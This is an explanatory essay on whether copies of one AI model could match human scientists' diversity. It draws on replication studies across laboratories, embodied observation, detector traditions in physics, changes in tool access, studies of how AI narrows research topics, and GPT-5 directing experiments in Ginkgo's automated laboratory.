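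They accept that AI is good at combining known mechanisms and applying them in new conditions, but they doubt that it can yet add a new variable to a science. For example, ecologists could long describe how wolves hunt elk and elk eat willows, but they had no single term for the way removing a top predator changes vegetation and even the shape of rivers. Once they had the term "trophic cascade", they could measure how strong a cascade was and test where cascades occur.

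Suppose a marine biologist on a familiar reef notices that the water's surface feels oddly tacky a few hours before a plankton bloom. A system that records acidity and temperature can flag an unusual value of either, but it would miss this change because it does not measure tackiness. Van Stan and colleagues call this an out-of-ontology encounter, as distinct from an extreme value of something already measured. They think a biologist's body can register such changes because it evolved under the same physical conditions as the organisms around it, and because years on the reef have given the biologist an unspoken sense of how it should be.

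They also consider a robot that could walk through a forest, take samples and learn new procedures. They argue that it would lack a living body's vulnerability to the heat, light and damp that also affect the plants and animals being studied. In their view, bodies help people notice things worth investigating, and experiments can then weed out the mistakes. They don't claim that bodily intuition is reliable. Doctors' hunches, they point out, do worse than statistical models in well-defined prediction tasks, and human senses favour whatever human biology responds to.

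The water example is an illustration, as are the similar scenes of an ornithologist who hears that a voice is missing from the dawn chorus and a botanist who feels drought in a leaf. The documented cases in the same article give less support to the idea. In one, researchers sitting around a campfire looked at the tracks that fishers (animals related to martens) had left on recording plates, and guessed that the fine patterns in the paw prints were unique to each animal. They were right, and could then follow individuals, but a good photograph of the plates would have shown the patterns too. In another, adding human volunteers to an automated system that identifies African animals in photographs cut errors on rare species from about 35% to about 9%, and kept unusual cases that the system had smoothed away. The volunteers judged the images better than the software did, but they too saw the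 animals only in pictures.

Van Stan and colleagues also say that the contact could take place on a reef, in a greenhouse or in a DNA sequencing facility, as long as it lasts. Humans share no evolutionary history with a sequencing machine, so any benefit of contact there must come from long familiarity. A copy of an AI model could in principle gain the same familiarity if it watched one machine or one reef for years and its weights changed as it watched.

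They propose testing whether conceptual breakthroughs come more often from researchers who share more of the conditions of what they study. Nobody seems to have run this test. Astronomy is a difficulty for the idea, since astronomers share almost nothing with their subject. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell noticed a small patch of "scruff" on the paper chart of a radio telescope, which turned out to be the first known pulsar, a new category of star. No human sense detects radio waves, but Bell had long practice with that telescope, which she had helped to build, and with many metres of its charts. Her discovery fits the view that familiarity matters, but counts against the view that it has to come from shared biology.

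### Sensors that differ more than bodies do

The example of the tacky water depends on a system that stores only quantities somebody has already named, but many sensors store more. A microphone left in a wood records the whole dawn chorus, including the gap where a bird used to sing, even if nobody has defined a variable for it. People also can't sense everything, including magnetic fields and ultrasound.

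In *Sounds emitted by plants under stress are airborne and informative* (2023), Khait and colleagues found that tomato and tobacco plants short of water made some tens of clicks an hour, while healthy ones made fewer than one. The clicks are too high for human ears, but a machine-learning program could often use them to identify what was wrong with the plant. A botanist who can feel drought in a leaf may therefore have an advantage over an AI with a camera, but not necessarily over one with a microphone.

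One reply to the argument from bodies is that human bodies differ only within narrow limits. Even a group that included Vermeij, Díaz-Merced and a perfumer would have no member who sensed infrared light, electric fields or the vibrations of a tree trunk. Ten copies with ten different sets of sensors could start from more varied observations than any ten people.

Giving copies of a model different sensors might vary what they record much more than how they interpret it. A model that learned mainly from text and ordinary pictures has little experience of raw ultrasound. If other software first turns the recording into a graph or a list of named events, the copies lose whatever the software discarded, and they all read the result with the same habits. A copy would probably need further training on an unfamiliar signal to develop an intuition for it. Pooling would also give each copy access to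 the others' recordings, though a year of sound from a reef is so much data that most copies might never go through it.

People also choose which sensors to install, usually with a purpose in mind. An oceanographer might install a buoy to measure acidity and phosphorus, whereas a diver's skin senses the water on every dive, whatever the dive is for. Broad, continuous recording would narrow this difference, but it costs money to collect and store data that nobody has a reason to want yet.

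### Why AI helps less at the bench than at the desk

At present, most scientists who use AI do so away from their experiments. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 hands-on researchers, in fields from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour, and identifies three main barriers to using AI for physical tasks.

The barrier that came up most often was the damage a mistake could do. A neuroscientist who implants sensors in rats spends about six months acquiring and training the animals and three months building the devices, and a single operation can take eight hours or more. Bad advice could kill the rat and waste all that work. The surroundings were another barrier. Clean rooms ban phones and laptops, gloves have cells or chemicals on them, wireless signals can disturb recordings from electrodes, and a bright screen can distract a chimpanzee. The remaining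 barrier was tacit knowledge and judgement. A student testing a robot in deserts and on volcanoes could not get useful help from ChatGPT because the student could not describe how the robot moved. A primate researcher could tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight and thought computer vision was still far behind.

Only the last of these barriers involves knowledge gained through the body. The others concern trust and access, and better-tested systems or a screen on the laboratory wall might remove them. One interviewee told Hou and colleagues about a labmate who left a cell incubator open, which ended an experiment and set the work back by weeks. The interviewee imagined a system that would detect the open door and sound an alarm in another room. A cheap sensor would have done better than a person here, because nobody was in the room to notice the door.

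The study recorded people's opinions and did not test what AI could do for them. The sample was small and leaned towards students and early-career researchers, most of whom had chatbots in mind. Some had already found AI useful away from their desks. While building equipment in the field, the primate researcher used ChatGPT's voice mode to ask which blade would cut acrylic.

A much larger study found a similar divide. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But the time saved does not turn into discoveries at the same rate. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages,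 such as experiments and data collection, and that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may over-represent heavy AI users. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) looked at what 1,819 academic scientists asked ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

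The divide comes mainly from how people check results. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check a model's prediction of what a protein does, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that computational fields can go through the whole cycle without leaving the computer. Gamble explains that in physical fields, checking a model's output means running the experiment. Automated laboratories can take over some of this work, but James Zou of Stanford told Hall that they are expensive and still mostly handle certain kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

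However, physical work is not the main obstacle for most scientists. Gamble reports that experiments or data collection hold up nearly a quarter of scientists, and about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

The shortage of experiments limits what copies could gain from their own sensors and robots. A developer can quickly start another thousand copies but can't quickly build another thousand reef stations or animal laboratories, so most copies would have to share the observations of a few. The shortage also affects which ideas get tested. About half of the surveyed scientists said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, although most also said that it had widened research agendas. If a hundred copies each proposed a different experiment and a laboratory could run only five, the variety of the results would depend mostly on how someone chose the five.

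## Why do laboratories that follow the same protocol get different results?

A protocol gives written instructions for an experiment, including the materials, the quantities and the order of the steps. No protocol covers everything, and scientists fill the gaps with the habits of their own laboratory. This usually goes unnoticed because few laboratories run the same experiment at the same time. Some laboratories that did so got different results, and a few spent years trying to remove the difference.

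### Worms, breast cells and mice

*A long journey to reproducible results*, a 2017 commentary in *Nature*, opens with a phone call that the biologist Gordon Lithgow received in the early 2000s. A colleague had spent nearly a year failing to reproduce one of Lithgow's findings about ageing and was about to publish the failure. By 2017, Lithgow's laboratory in California had joined two others, at Rutgers University and the University of Oregon, in a programme to find compounds that reliably lengthen the lives of *Caenorhabditis* worms. Bringing the three laboratories' results into line took years and about 100,000 worms.

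The three laboratories began by comparing their methods. *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds* (Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues, 2017) reports extensive differences in how they prepared the growth medium, grew the bacteria that the worms eat, handled the animals and ran the experiments. Worm laboratories differ even in how long they keep the medium before using it, according to *Applying C. elegans to the Industrial Drug Discovery Process to Slow Aging*. So the three agreed on a single protocol for everything, which ran to hundreds of pages. They used the same reagents, took their worms from one frozen stock and excluded any population that had starved within three generations. They also spent more than a year running pilot experiments and discussing methods "in excruciating detail", according to the programme's leaders, quoted in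 the University of Oregon's *UO’s Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast*. After that, in tests on about 21,000 worms from 22 strains, which laboratory had kept the worms made no difference on average.

The laboratories then gave ten compounds to six strains. Six of the compounds lengthened life in at least one strain, but only the dye Thioflavin T worked in all six strains, and in one of them it worked only at a lower dose. The other four (aspirin, curcumin, quercetin and valproic acid) had no reliable effect, although earlier studies had reported that each of them worked. Valproic acid probably failed because the programme gave it only to adult worms, whereas an earlier team had given it from conception. The laboratories never tested the procedures one by one, so they know that standardising worked but not which of their original differences had mattered.

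Two laboratories studying human breast tissue got different results from the same protocol because they agitated the tissue differently. *Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines et al., 2014) describes how a group in Berkeley and a group in Boston tried to isolate the same types of cell using FACS (fluorescence-activated cell sorting). In FACS, glowing antibodies stick to particular proteins on a cell's surface, and a machine sorts the cells by how brightly they glow. The two groups got different profiles of cells, and they checked the tissue, the reagents and the machines without finding the reason. They discovered it only when scientists from both groups did the work side by side. Before sorting, both groups broke the tissue into single cells by soaking it in enzymes and keeping it moving. One group stirred it vigorously for several hours, while the other rocked it more gently for much longer. Once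 both groups agitated the tissue in the same way, their profiles matched.

Neither group had made a mistake. *Of Mice and Women*, a review of research on breast stem cells, explains that the enzymes in this step can cut off the surface proteins the antibodies are meant to bind, so the machine counts a cell that has lost a protein as one that never had it.

In mouse studies, the cause is often unknown. In *Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999), John Crabbe, Douglas Wahlsten and Bruce Dudek tested eight strains on six behaviours at the same time in laboratories in Portland, Edmonton and Albany. They used the same apparatus and protocols and matched many features of the mice's surroundings. The strains differed markedly at every site, but results also differed between sites, and in some tests the size of the genetic difference depended on the laboratory. Crabbe later said, in the National Research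 Council's *Plenary Lecture* (2004), that genes and environment can interact like this even when nobody can identify the environmental cause.

The person doing the test may be one cause. According to McGill University's *The scent of a man* (2014), scientists had long whispered at conferences that their rodents seemed to be aware of them. *Olfactory exposure to males, including men, causes stress and related analgesia* (Sorge, Martin, Isbester and colleagues, 2014) showed that the experimenter's presence could change results. Having a man nearby stressed mice and rats as much as 15 minutes of confinement in a tube did, and the stress made them less sensitive to pain. Women had no such effect. A T-shirt that a man had worn overnight had the same effect as the man himself, so the animals were reacting to smell. According to Scientific American's *Male researchers stress out rodents*, male cats,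 dogs and guinea pigs also had the effect. A man who knows about the problem can easily remedy it by sitting in the room for a while before the test begins.

McGill's researchers called the experimenter's sex a major reason why animal studies fail to replicate. A later experiment suggests that people account for only a small part of the differences between laboratories. In *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?* (von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues, 2022), twelve people tested the same two strains of mice, with four people each in Bern, Münster and Osnabrück. Across ten measures, the laboratory typically explained 25% of the variation and the person 5%. The laboratories even differed on which strain stood up on its hind legs more often. In one it was the first strain, in another the second, and in the third there was no difference. However, this experiment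 did not measure pain, and each person had handled the mice at least three times beforehand, which may have accustomed the animals to that person's smell.

### Habits taught by example

Some habits that affect results are so ordinary that researchers may not think of them as part of the method. *Application of human induced pluripotent stem cells for tissue modeling and therapy*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison of research teams that grew nerve cells from the same human stem-cell lines with the same protocols. Differences between the teams accounted for up to 60% of the variation in the results. Among other things, the teams differed in whether they fed the cells at weekends, how much medium they changed at a time and whether they used frozen cells. Published methods often leave out such details.

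Newcomers learn these habits from whoever works at the next bench, as the Glasgow physicists learned to grease a thread, and later teach them to others the same way. Nobody has a reason to mention a habit that everyone in the laboratory shares. People noticed the difference in stirring because someone who did it another way was there to watch.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared such traditions in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). An epistemic culture is the practices and arrangements, some necessary and some accidental, through which people in a field come to know what they know. Particle physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, spent much of their time studying how their own detector distorted or missed the particles they were looking for. When a procedure failed, molecular biologists changed one thing after another until it worked, and rarely investigated the cause.

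Knorr Cetina compared whole fields, but the biologists' way of working would also make procedures increasingly different between laboratories in the same field. Each laboratory would keep the first version that worked for it, including some steps that make no difference and some that matter for reasons nobody there knows. The researchers in the worm programme studied their own procedures, as the physicists tended to do, and this took years that they could have spent testing compounds.

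### Is the disagreement only noise?

Laboratories can also disagree by chance, even when their methods are identical. Suppose a compound lengthens life, and an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting this. Two laboratories running it will disagree when one detects the effect and the other misses it, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If each has only a 50% chance, they will disagree half the time. Petrascheck and Miller (2017), in *Computational Analysis of Lifespan Experiment Reproducibility*, built a model of worm lifespans from 5,026 animals to study how much disagreement chance could cause. They point out that most treatments lengthen life only slightly compared with how much lifespan varies among genetically identical worms, so a real effect is hard to reproduce even when nobody makes a mistake.

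In the worm programme, even after the laboratories had standardised everything they could, repeating a test in the same laboratory a month later could change the result as much as switching to another species. Someone who compared one trial from each of two laboratories might therefore conclude that the laboratories differed, when two trials in either laboratory could have differed just as much.

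If chance were the whole explanation, the answer would be to use more animals, and local habits would hardly matter. But more animals help only with chance. Suppose the true effect of a treatment varies between laboratories with variance τ², because their noises, smells and microbes differ, and individual animals within a laboratory vary with variance σ². If L laboratories share n treated and n untreated animals equally, the average effect they measure varies around the average for all laboratories with variance

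τ²/L + 2σ²/n

Adding animals shrinks only the second term, so a single laboratory with unlimited mice would still have all of τ². It would also be more confident in its result, because it would calculate its margin of error from the differences between its own animals.

Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, estimated how much differences between laboratories matter, using simulations based on 440 published animal studies of 13 treatments. Their main example was cooling rodents after a stroke, which reduced the damaged area of the brain by about 48% on average. They simulated experiments on 24 animals, taking the data either from one randomly chosen study or in equal parts from several. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true effect 95% of the time, contained the average effect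 only 48% of the time with one laboratory, 73% with two and 87% with four. Experiments failed to detect any effect 18% of the time with one laboratory and 13% with four. Using more animals in a single laboratory narrowed the intervals but made them less likely to contain the average effect.

Spreading only 12 animals over three laboratories, however, raised the proportion of missed effects from 30% to 36%, so very small samples are a separate problem. The published studies also used different strains and sometimes different species. Laboratories that planned an experiment together would probably differ less.

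An experiment with real mice also suggests that small samples are not the main problem. In *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved* (2023), three laboratories repeated 152 comparisons between types of mice, some of them treated with a drug. Fifty-three of the differences held up across the laboratories. The original single-laboratory studies had found 46 of these, so using too few animals had made them miss at most seven. But they had also reported 59 differences that did not hold up.

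Disagreement between laboratories can also reveal something that neither would have found alone. *Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* describes how laboratories at Brown and Johns Hopkins bought breast-cancer cells from the same batch and followed the same procedures. Their cells looked different and responded differently to oestrogen, although the standard identity test found no difference. Johns Hopkins sent its cells to Brown, where one person examined both sets and still saw the difference. The cause was genetic variation within the frozen batch. A laboratory working alone would have assumed its result was true of these cells in general.

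Strict standardisation can also reveal hidden conditions. After removing most of the differences between laboratories, researchers in the worm programme noticed that populations of some strains were either short-lived or long-lived, with little in between. In one strain, 13 populations were short-lived and 12 long-lived. The evidence suggested that the experimenter, site, batch of reagents and overall temperature were not responsible, and the cause was still unknown when Lucanic and colleagues published their results. In less standardised experiments, people might have blamed the difference on sloppy work. Even so, Lucanic and colleagues warn that if everyone in a field followed one method, the field could lose the chance discoveries that come from varying it.

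A single laboratory can try to create useful variation itself, but such attempts have had limited success. Von Kortzfleisch and colleagues found that three laboratories' results agreed no better when each divided the testing among three people than when one person tested the same number of mice. *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results* reports a study of six laboratories in which mixing mice from several breeders did not help either. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (2011) describes an experiment in which varying the animals' age and cages also had too weak an effect to make up for the differences between six laboratories. Laboratories seem to differ in many small ways, so deliberately changing one or two of them reproduces little of the variation.

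### What notebooks can pass on to a model

A model that learns from published papers gets the protocol without most of these habits. Laboratory notebooks record more of what happened, including the failures. *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016) describes a program trained on such records. Raccuglia and colleagues went through old notebooks at Haverford College in Pennsylvania and entered nearly 4,000 attempts to grow crystals from metal compounds and organic molecules. The program, much simpler than today's language models, learned from these attempts to predict whether a recipe would produce crystals. It needed the failures to learn which recipes would not work. When the team tried organic ingredients that were new to the laboratory, the program's recipes worked 89% of the time and the chemists' own recipes 78%. The team also converted the program's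 predictions into a chain of simple questions about the ingredients, which gave the chemists new hypotheses about why some recipes work.

People used to have to turn laboratory notebooks into tables of ingredients, temperatures and outcomes before software could use them. A language model can read the notes as the scientist wrote them, but notes mix facts with doubts and plans. If a scientist writes "I am not sure the second read is reliable", an AI system that treats this doubt as a fact might throw the data away.

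Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Notes2Skills*, try to prevent this. A language model picks out the statements in the notes that should affect later work and labels each as a fact, a judgement or a suggestion, according to how firmly the note's author put it. An ordinary program then converts the labelled statements into a "skill", a file of guidance for AI agents, with the author's words attached. An agent that uses the file may discard data or cut a recording short only if both the notes and the recording support it.

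The test used 48 recordings from three laboratory sessions with a nanopore, a tiny hole in which passing molecules disturb an electric current. When people had checked the labels, the system made the same decision as experts on 88% of recordings in one session (15 of 17), 100% in another (22 of 22) and 78% in the third (7 of 9). When a language model did the labelling unaided, agreement dropped to 82%, 68% and 22%, mostly because the model treated too many statements as guidance. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, so a current one might do better.

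Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of instrument and used a single model to make the decisions. Collecting the notes also took a long collaboration with senior researchers at two institutions, which would be hard to repeat on a large scale. They do not claim to recover expertise that the scientist never wrote down.

Local habits are especially likely to be missing from notebooks. Someone who always feeds the cells on Saturdays has little reason to write it down each week. Even a complete record from one laboratory would not show whether the habit mattered, because if the habit never varied, the data would contain nothing to compare it with. The Haverford program learned which recipes work in that laboratory, with its equipment and its chemists' routines. To learn how the routines affect the results, a model would need records from laboratories with different routines,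 and those records would have to include the routines.

### How copies could inherit one laboratory's conditions

If a hundred copies of an AI model run experiments in the same automated laboratory with one standard procedure, they all use the same water, suppliers and stirring speed. When a result depends on one of these, all hundred copies will get it, and it will look as though a hundred researchers had confirmed it. In the formula above, L is still 1, however many animals the copies use.

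*Automated Home-Cage Testing as a Tool to Improve Reproducibility of Behavioral Research?* raises the same concern about automation without AI. Machines that test mice in their own cages reduce the experimenter's influence, but making conditions more uniform can also exaggerate one laboratory's peculiarities. Machines can also introduce peculiarities of their own. When the worm programme began recording deaths automatically, it found that the effects of some compounds depended on the testing method (*Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species reveals assay-specific effects*).

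Spreading the copies over several laboratories would raise L, but perhaps by less than spreading human scientists over them would. When a protocol left room for choice about stirring, the people in Berkeley and Boston followed different traditions. Copies would probably fill such a gap with whatever their shared training makes most likely, so ten copies in ten cities might all stir the same way. Different water, air and animals would still make their results differ, but the differences that come from habit would be smaller.

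Automated laboratories have an advantage over people because a robot can record the stirring speed in every run and vary it on purpose. Copies of an AI model could therefore quickly check a condition that the two breast-tissue groups took a long time to suspect. But a copy would first have to think of varying the stirring, and the mouse experiments suggest that varying the obvious conditions misses most of the differences between laboratories.

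## How do instruments and available data decide what gets studied?

Scientists with different instruments may be measuring different things, whereas laboratories with the same equipment measure the same thing even though their results can differ. An instrument makes some questions easy to answer and cannot answer others. People who have used one for years also learn to trust the kind of evidence it produces.

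### Pictures and counts in particle physics

In *What can particle physicists count on?* (1999), the historian Galison outlines his book *Image and Logic*, which follows two groups of twentieth-century physicists who studied the same particles with different detectors.

The image tradition began with the cloud chamber, which Charles Wilson developed from attempts to imitate the weather in a laboratory. A charged particle that crosses the chamber's very damp air leaves a trail of droplets that a camera can photograph. Later detectors recorded tracks in photographic emulsion or as lines of bubbles in a liquid. The logic tradition began with the Geiger–Müller counter, which gives an electrical pulse when a particle passes but does not show its path. Physicists wired several counters together so that the circuit registered only certain combinations of pulses, and later built spark chambers and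 wire chambers.

An American Scientist review of the book explains that the two groups disagreed about what counted as proof. Image physicists looked for a "golden event", a photograph so clear that it could establish a new particle by itself. In 1964, a team at Brookhaven in New York announced the omega-minus particle based on one bubble-chamber picture. Logic physicists considered any single event meaningless, so they collected large numbers of events and relied on the statistics. However, one picture may show a freak coincidence, and a counter can miss a particle that nobody thought to set it up for.

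Students learned these standards along with the equipment. Robert Millikan taught Carl Anderson, who taught Donald Glaser, the inventor of the bubble chamber, and each generation passed on skills in optics, photography and the reading of tracks. Physicists in the two traditions also disagreed about what an experimenter does. When Luis Alvarez turned bubble chamber work into something like factory work, logic physicists rejected this way of working because they wanted to build, run and analyse their own experiments and keep control of the apparatus. The two traditions merged only in the last quarter of the century, after electronic detectors could produce detailed images of large numbers of events.

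*Strategies of Detection*, a history of the period from 1930 to 1950, disputes part of this. It finds that physicists combined evidence from many events whichever detector they used, so the two groups may have differed less in practice than in their ideals.

A copy of an AI model has probably read about both traditions and could apply either standard of proof if told to. But its reading can't replace a photograph that nobody took. If all copies receive their data as counts, none of them will notice an oddity that only a picture would show.

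### When a tool becomes easier to get

Different instruments may create variety, but giving everyone the same one doesn't necessarily reduce it. Two studies of sudden changes in access found that people's work became more varied.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) examines mice that scientists genetically engineered for research. In the 1990s, DuPont controlled the patents on two kinds. Oncomice carry added genes that make them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a chosen gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont's licence required annual progress reports, limited informal swaps between academics and entitled DuPont to revenue from any commercial product resulting from the research. Few institutions signed it. Some scientists used the mice anyway and risked being sued. Making a new mouse from scratch took at least 18 months.

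In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to let academics use Oncomice and Cre-lox mice under a simple, free licence. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier that already stocked Oncomice, began to distribute Cre-lox mice too.

A scientist who uses an engineered mouse normally cites the paper that first described it, so Murray and colleagues tracked citations to more than 2,000 such papers. About a tenth of the papers described mice covered by the agreements, and most of the others described mice that academics could already get freely. The researchers compared the change in citations to the papers on DuPont's mice with the change for the other papers over the same years, which removes any trend common to both.

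Research citing DuPont's mice increased by 22% to 43%, according to a summary in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020). Most of the extra citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited that mouse before. The new papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and used many keywords new to research on that mouse. The published version of the study (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) adds that people did not create fewer new mice after the change.

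The study doesn't measure what scientists would have done if the mice had stayed hard to get. Those put off by DuPont's terms had been working on something else, and some of that work presumably stopped when access became easier. More laboratories also came to depend on the same strains from the same supplier. Easier access can therefore standardise a field's materials while widening the range of questions people use them to study.

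Furman and Teodoridis studied a much cheaper tool, the Kinect. Microsoft launched it in November 2010 as a $150 games controller that tracked players' movements in three dimensions. Before then, researchers who wanted such data needed either ordinary cameras and a lot of custom software or a depth camera costing $10,000 to $20,000. A week after the launch, a Spanish student released software that let any computer use the Kinect. Hardly anyone had expected this, so researchers could not have planned projects around it.

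The study covers papers in computer science and electrical engineering from 2007 to 2014. It compares researchers who worked on motion sensing with others who, before the launch, had similar output, numbers of co-authors and ranges of subjects. A program sorted the papers' summaries into about 50 topics.

| Change relative to similar researchers | Papers per year | Distinct topics per year |
|---|---|---|
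| Already worked on motion sensing | +9% | +5% |
| Took it up after the launch | +65% | +43% |
| Took it up after the launch, leaving out motion-sensing papers | +36% | +21% |

One of the newcomers, who had worked on sound waves, began developing ways to detect seizures in infants from sound and video. But the figures for newcomers probably exaggerate the Kinect's effect, because Furman and Teodoridis identified them by their later papers on motion sensing, and people chosen for taking up a new subject will tend to cover more subjects. Leaving out the motion-sensing papers removes some of this bias, but some of these people may have been branching out anyway. The estimate for established researchers, which is smaller, doesn't have this problem.

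The study also measures the range of topics each researcher covers, not the range the field covers. If a hundred people who each work on a different topic all add motion sensing, each doubles their range, but the field gains at most one topic and the researchers become more alike.

### The pull of existing data

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines how the use of AI tools relates to the range of topics studied across whole fields. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 of these as using AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts.

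Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Early-career scientists who used it also led their first project 1.37 years sooner. But the papers that used AI covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues measured this by converting each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculating how widely random batches of papers spread. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

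They also counted how often papers that cite the same earlier paper cite each other. This happened 22% less often when the earlier paper had used AI. In a new field, people who build on the same discovery usually also respond to one another. More of the people who built on AI papers responded only to the original, and some did nearly the same work, apparently without knowing of each other.

Hao and colleagues think the narrowing happened because people using AI gather in areas that already have plenty of data. How much AI researchers used on a topic was related to the amount of available data, but hardly at all to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding. A chemist can train a program on measurements of 100,000 compounds, but not on a reaction that people have seen only twice. Hao and colleagues worry that science will neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where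 there may never be much data. The narrowing did not come from AI papers leading to narrow follow-up work, since papers that cited an AI paper were spread 3.46% more widely than those that cited other papers.

The headline figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show whether science as a whole narrowed after AI arrived. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so its overall range could have grown throughout. Papers that share any one method, such as X-ray crystallography, might also lie closer together than papers in general. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI was the cause.

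The study is also about people, who chose their own topics and mostly used AI to analyse data. Much of that AI was older machine learning, and the evidence on language models is preliminary. The study therefore can't show how copies of a model would choose topics by themselves. But a copy with no laboratory can only use existing data, so it could well be drawn more strongly to data-rich areas than a person who can collect new data.

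AI can also weaken this pull by supplying data where there were none. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes people had measured, then predicted the shapes of many more. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) finds that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15% to 40%, relative to research on proteins that already had one. It finds no such shift in early drug development.

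### An AI model with a robot laboratory

AI models can now also order their own experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, which is done by mixing the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA and many chemicals.

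*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes experiments that GPT-5 designed and robots carried out. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells, with 78 different mixtures on each plate and four wells for each mixture. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots mixed the chemicals and, once the reactions had finished, measured how brightly each well glowed, since the protein they were making is fluorescent. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. The lab tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe.

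Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, and between rounds they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. When GPT-5 flagged that identical wells were giving very different results, the staff changed the stock solutions to make the robots' dispensing more accurate. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got access to the internet, data-analysis software and the paper describing the earlier record. The staff had also just improved the DNA and extract, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

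The laboratory also limited what GPT-5 could discover, because every reaction normally got the same amount of extract and DNA. Those two ingredients made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. Ginkgo used a sixth less extract and about 42% less DNA than that recipe, which alone cut the cost per litre by about 20%. This saving did not come from GPT-5's designs.

The plates also affected the results. Their wells let in less oxygen than test tubes do, so most mixtures made much less protein in them. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in plates. Another recipe did equally well in tubes and made 0.72 in plates. The robots did all the large-scale screening in plates, so GPT-5 may have passed over mixtures that would have been excellent in a tube. In the first rounds, it received only a file of protein yields. It was working in the logic tradition,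 without images that might have revealed something strange.

OpenAI says the results still need testing with other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins and detected nine.

Other laboratories are opening to remote users and to AI. In March 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) launched a service that lets researchers use more than 70 of its instruments from a web browser. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) describes AutoLabs, an AI system that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. Georgia Tech is giving researchers across the United States remote access to its equipment for AI-driven experiments on new materials. Carnegie Mellon University's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement* announces a government-funded project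 to make autonomous laboratories work together as one system.

### Would a shared laboratory give copies different data?

Suppose a hundred copies of one model each had an account at the same remote laboratory. With tens of thousands of possible mixtures to choose from, they could all order different experiments. They could also collect data on subjects where little exists, which people who only analyse existing data cannot do. But they would tend to choose whatever the laboratory does cheaply, so low prices might draw them to the same kinds of experiments, much as large datasets draw people to the same subjects.

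All hundred copies would also be subject to that laboratory's local conditions, so if low oxygen made one copy miss a good mixture, the rest would miss it too. Connecting many laboratories would help only as long as they stayed different, and having one AI system write the robots' instructions for all of them would make them more alike.

The mice and the Kinect suggest that shared equipment doesn't have to make research uniform. In both cases, though, the largest changes came from newcomers who brought questions from their earlier work, such as the sound researcher who turned to infant seizures. Copies that all start with the same instructions have no earlier work to draw on, so they would probably find much the same uses for a new tool. People could give the copies different problems before giving them the tool, which would be closer to what happened with the Kinect.

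A copy can also request something that the laboratory does not offer. GPT-5 proposed so many extra chemicals that the staff asked it to rank them. They bought the ones that were for sale, and several ended up in the best recipes. Most of the enzymes it proposed were not for sale, so it could not test them. Copies that share a single laboratory are all limited by what that laboratory can get. Using several laboratories with different budgets and suppliers would give the copies different experiments to choose from.

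## What does training in one discipline rather than another change?

Scientists with the same instruments and data can still disagree about what they are looking at. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn describes someone asking a leading chemist and a leading physicist whether a single helium atom is a molecule. Both answered immediately. The chemist said yes, because the atom behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, which explains a gas's pressure and temperature by the motion of its particles. The physicist said no, because helium has no molecular spectrum, the pattern of light that bound atoms produce as they vibrate and rotate.

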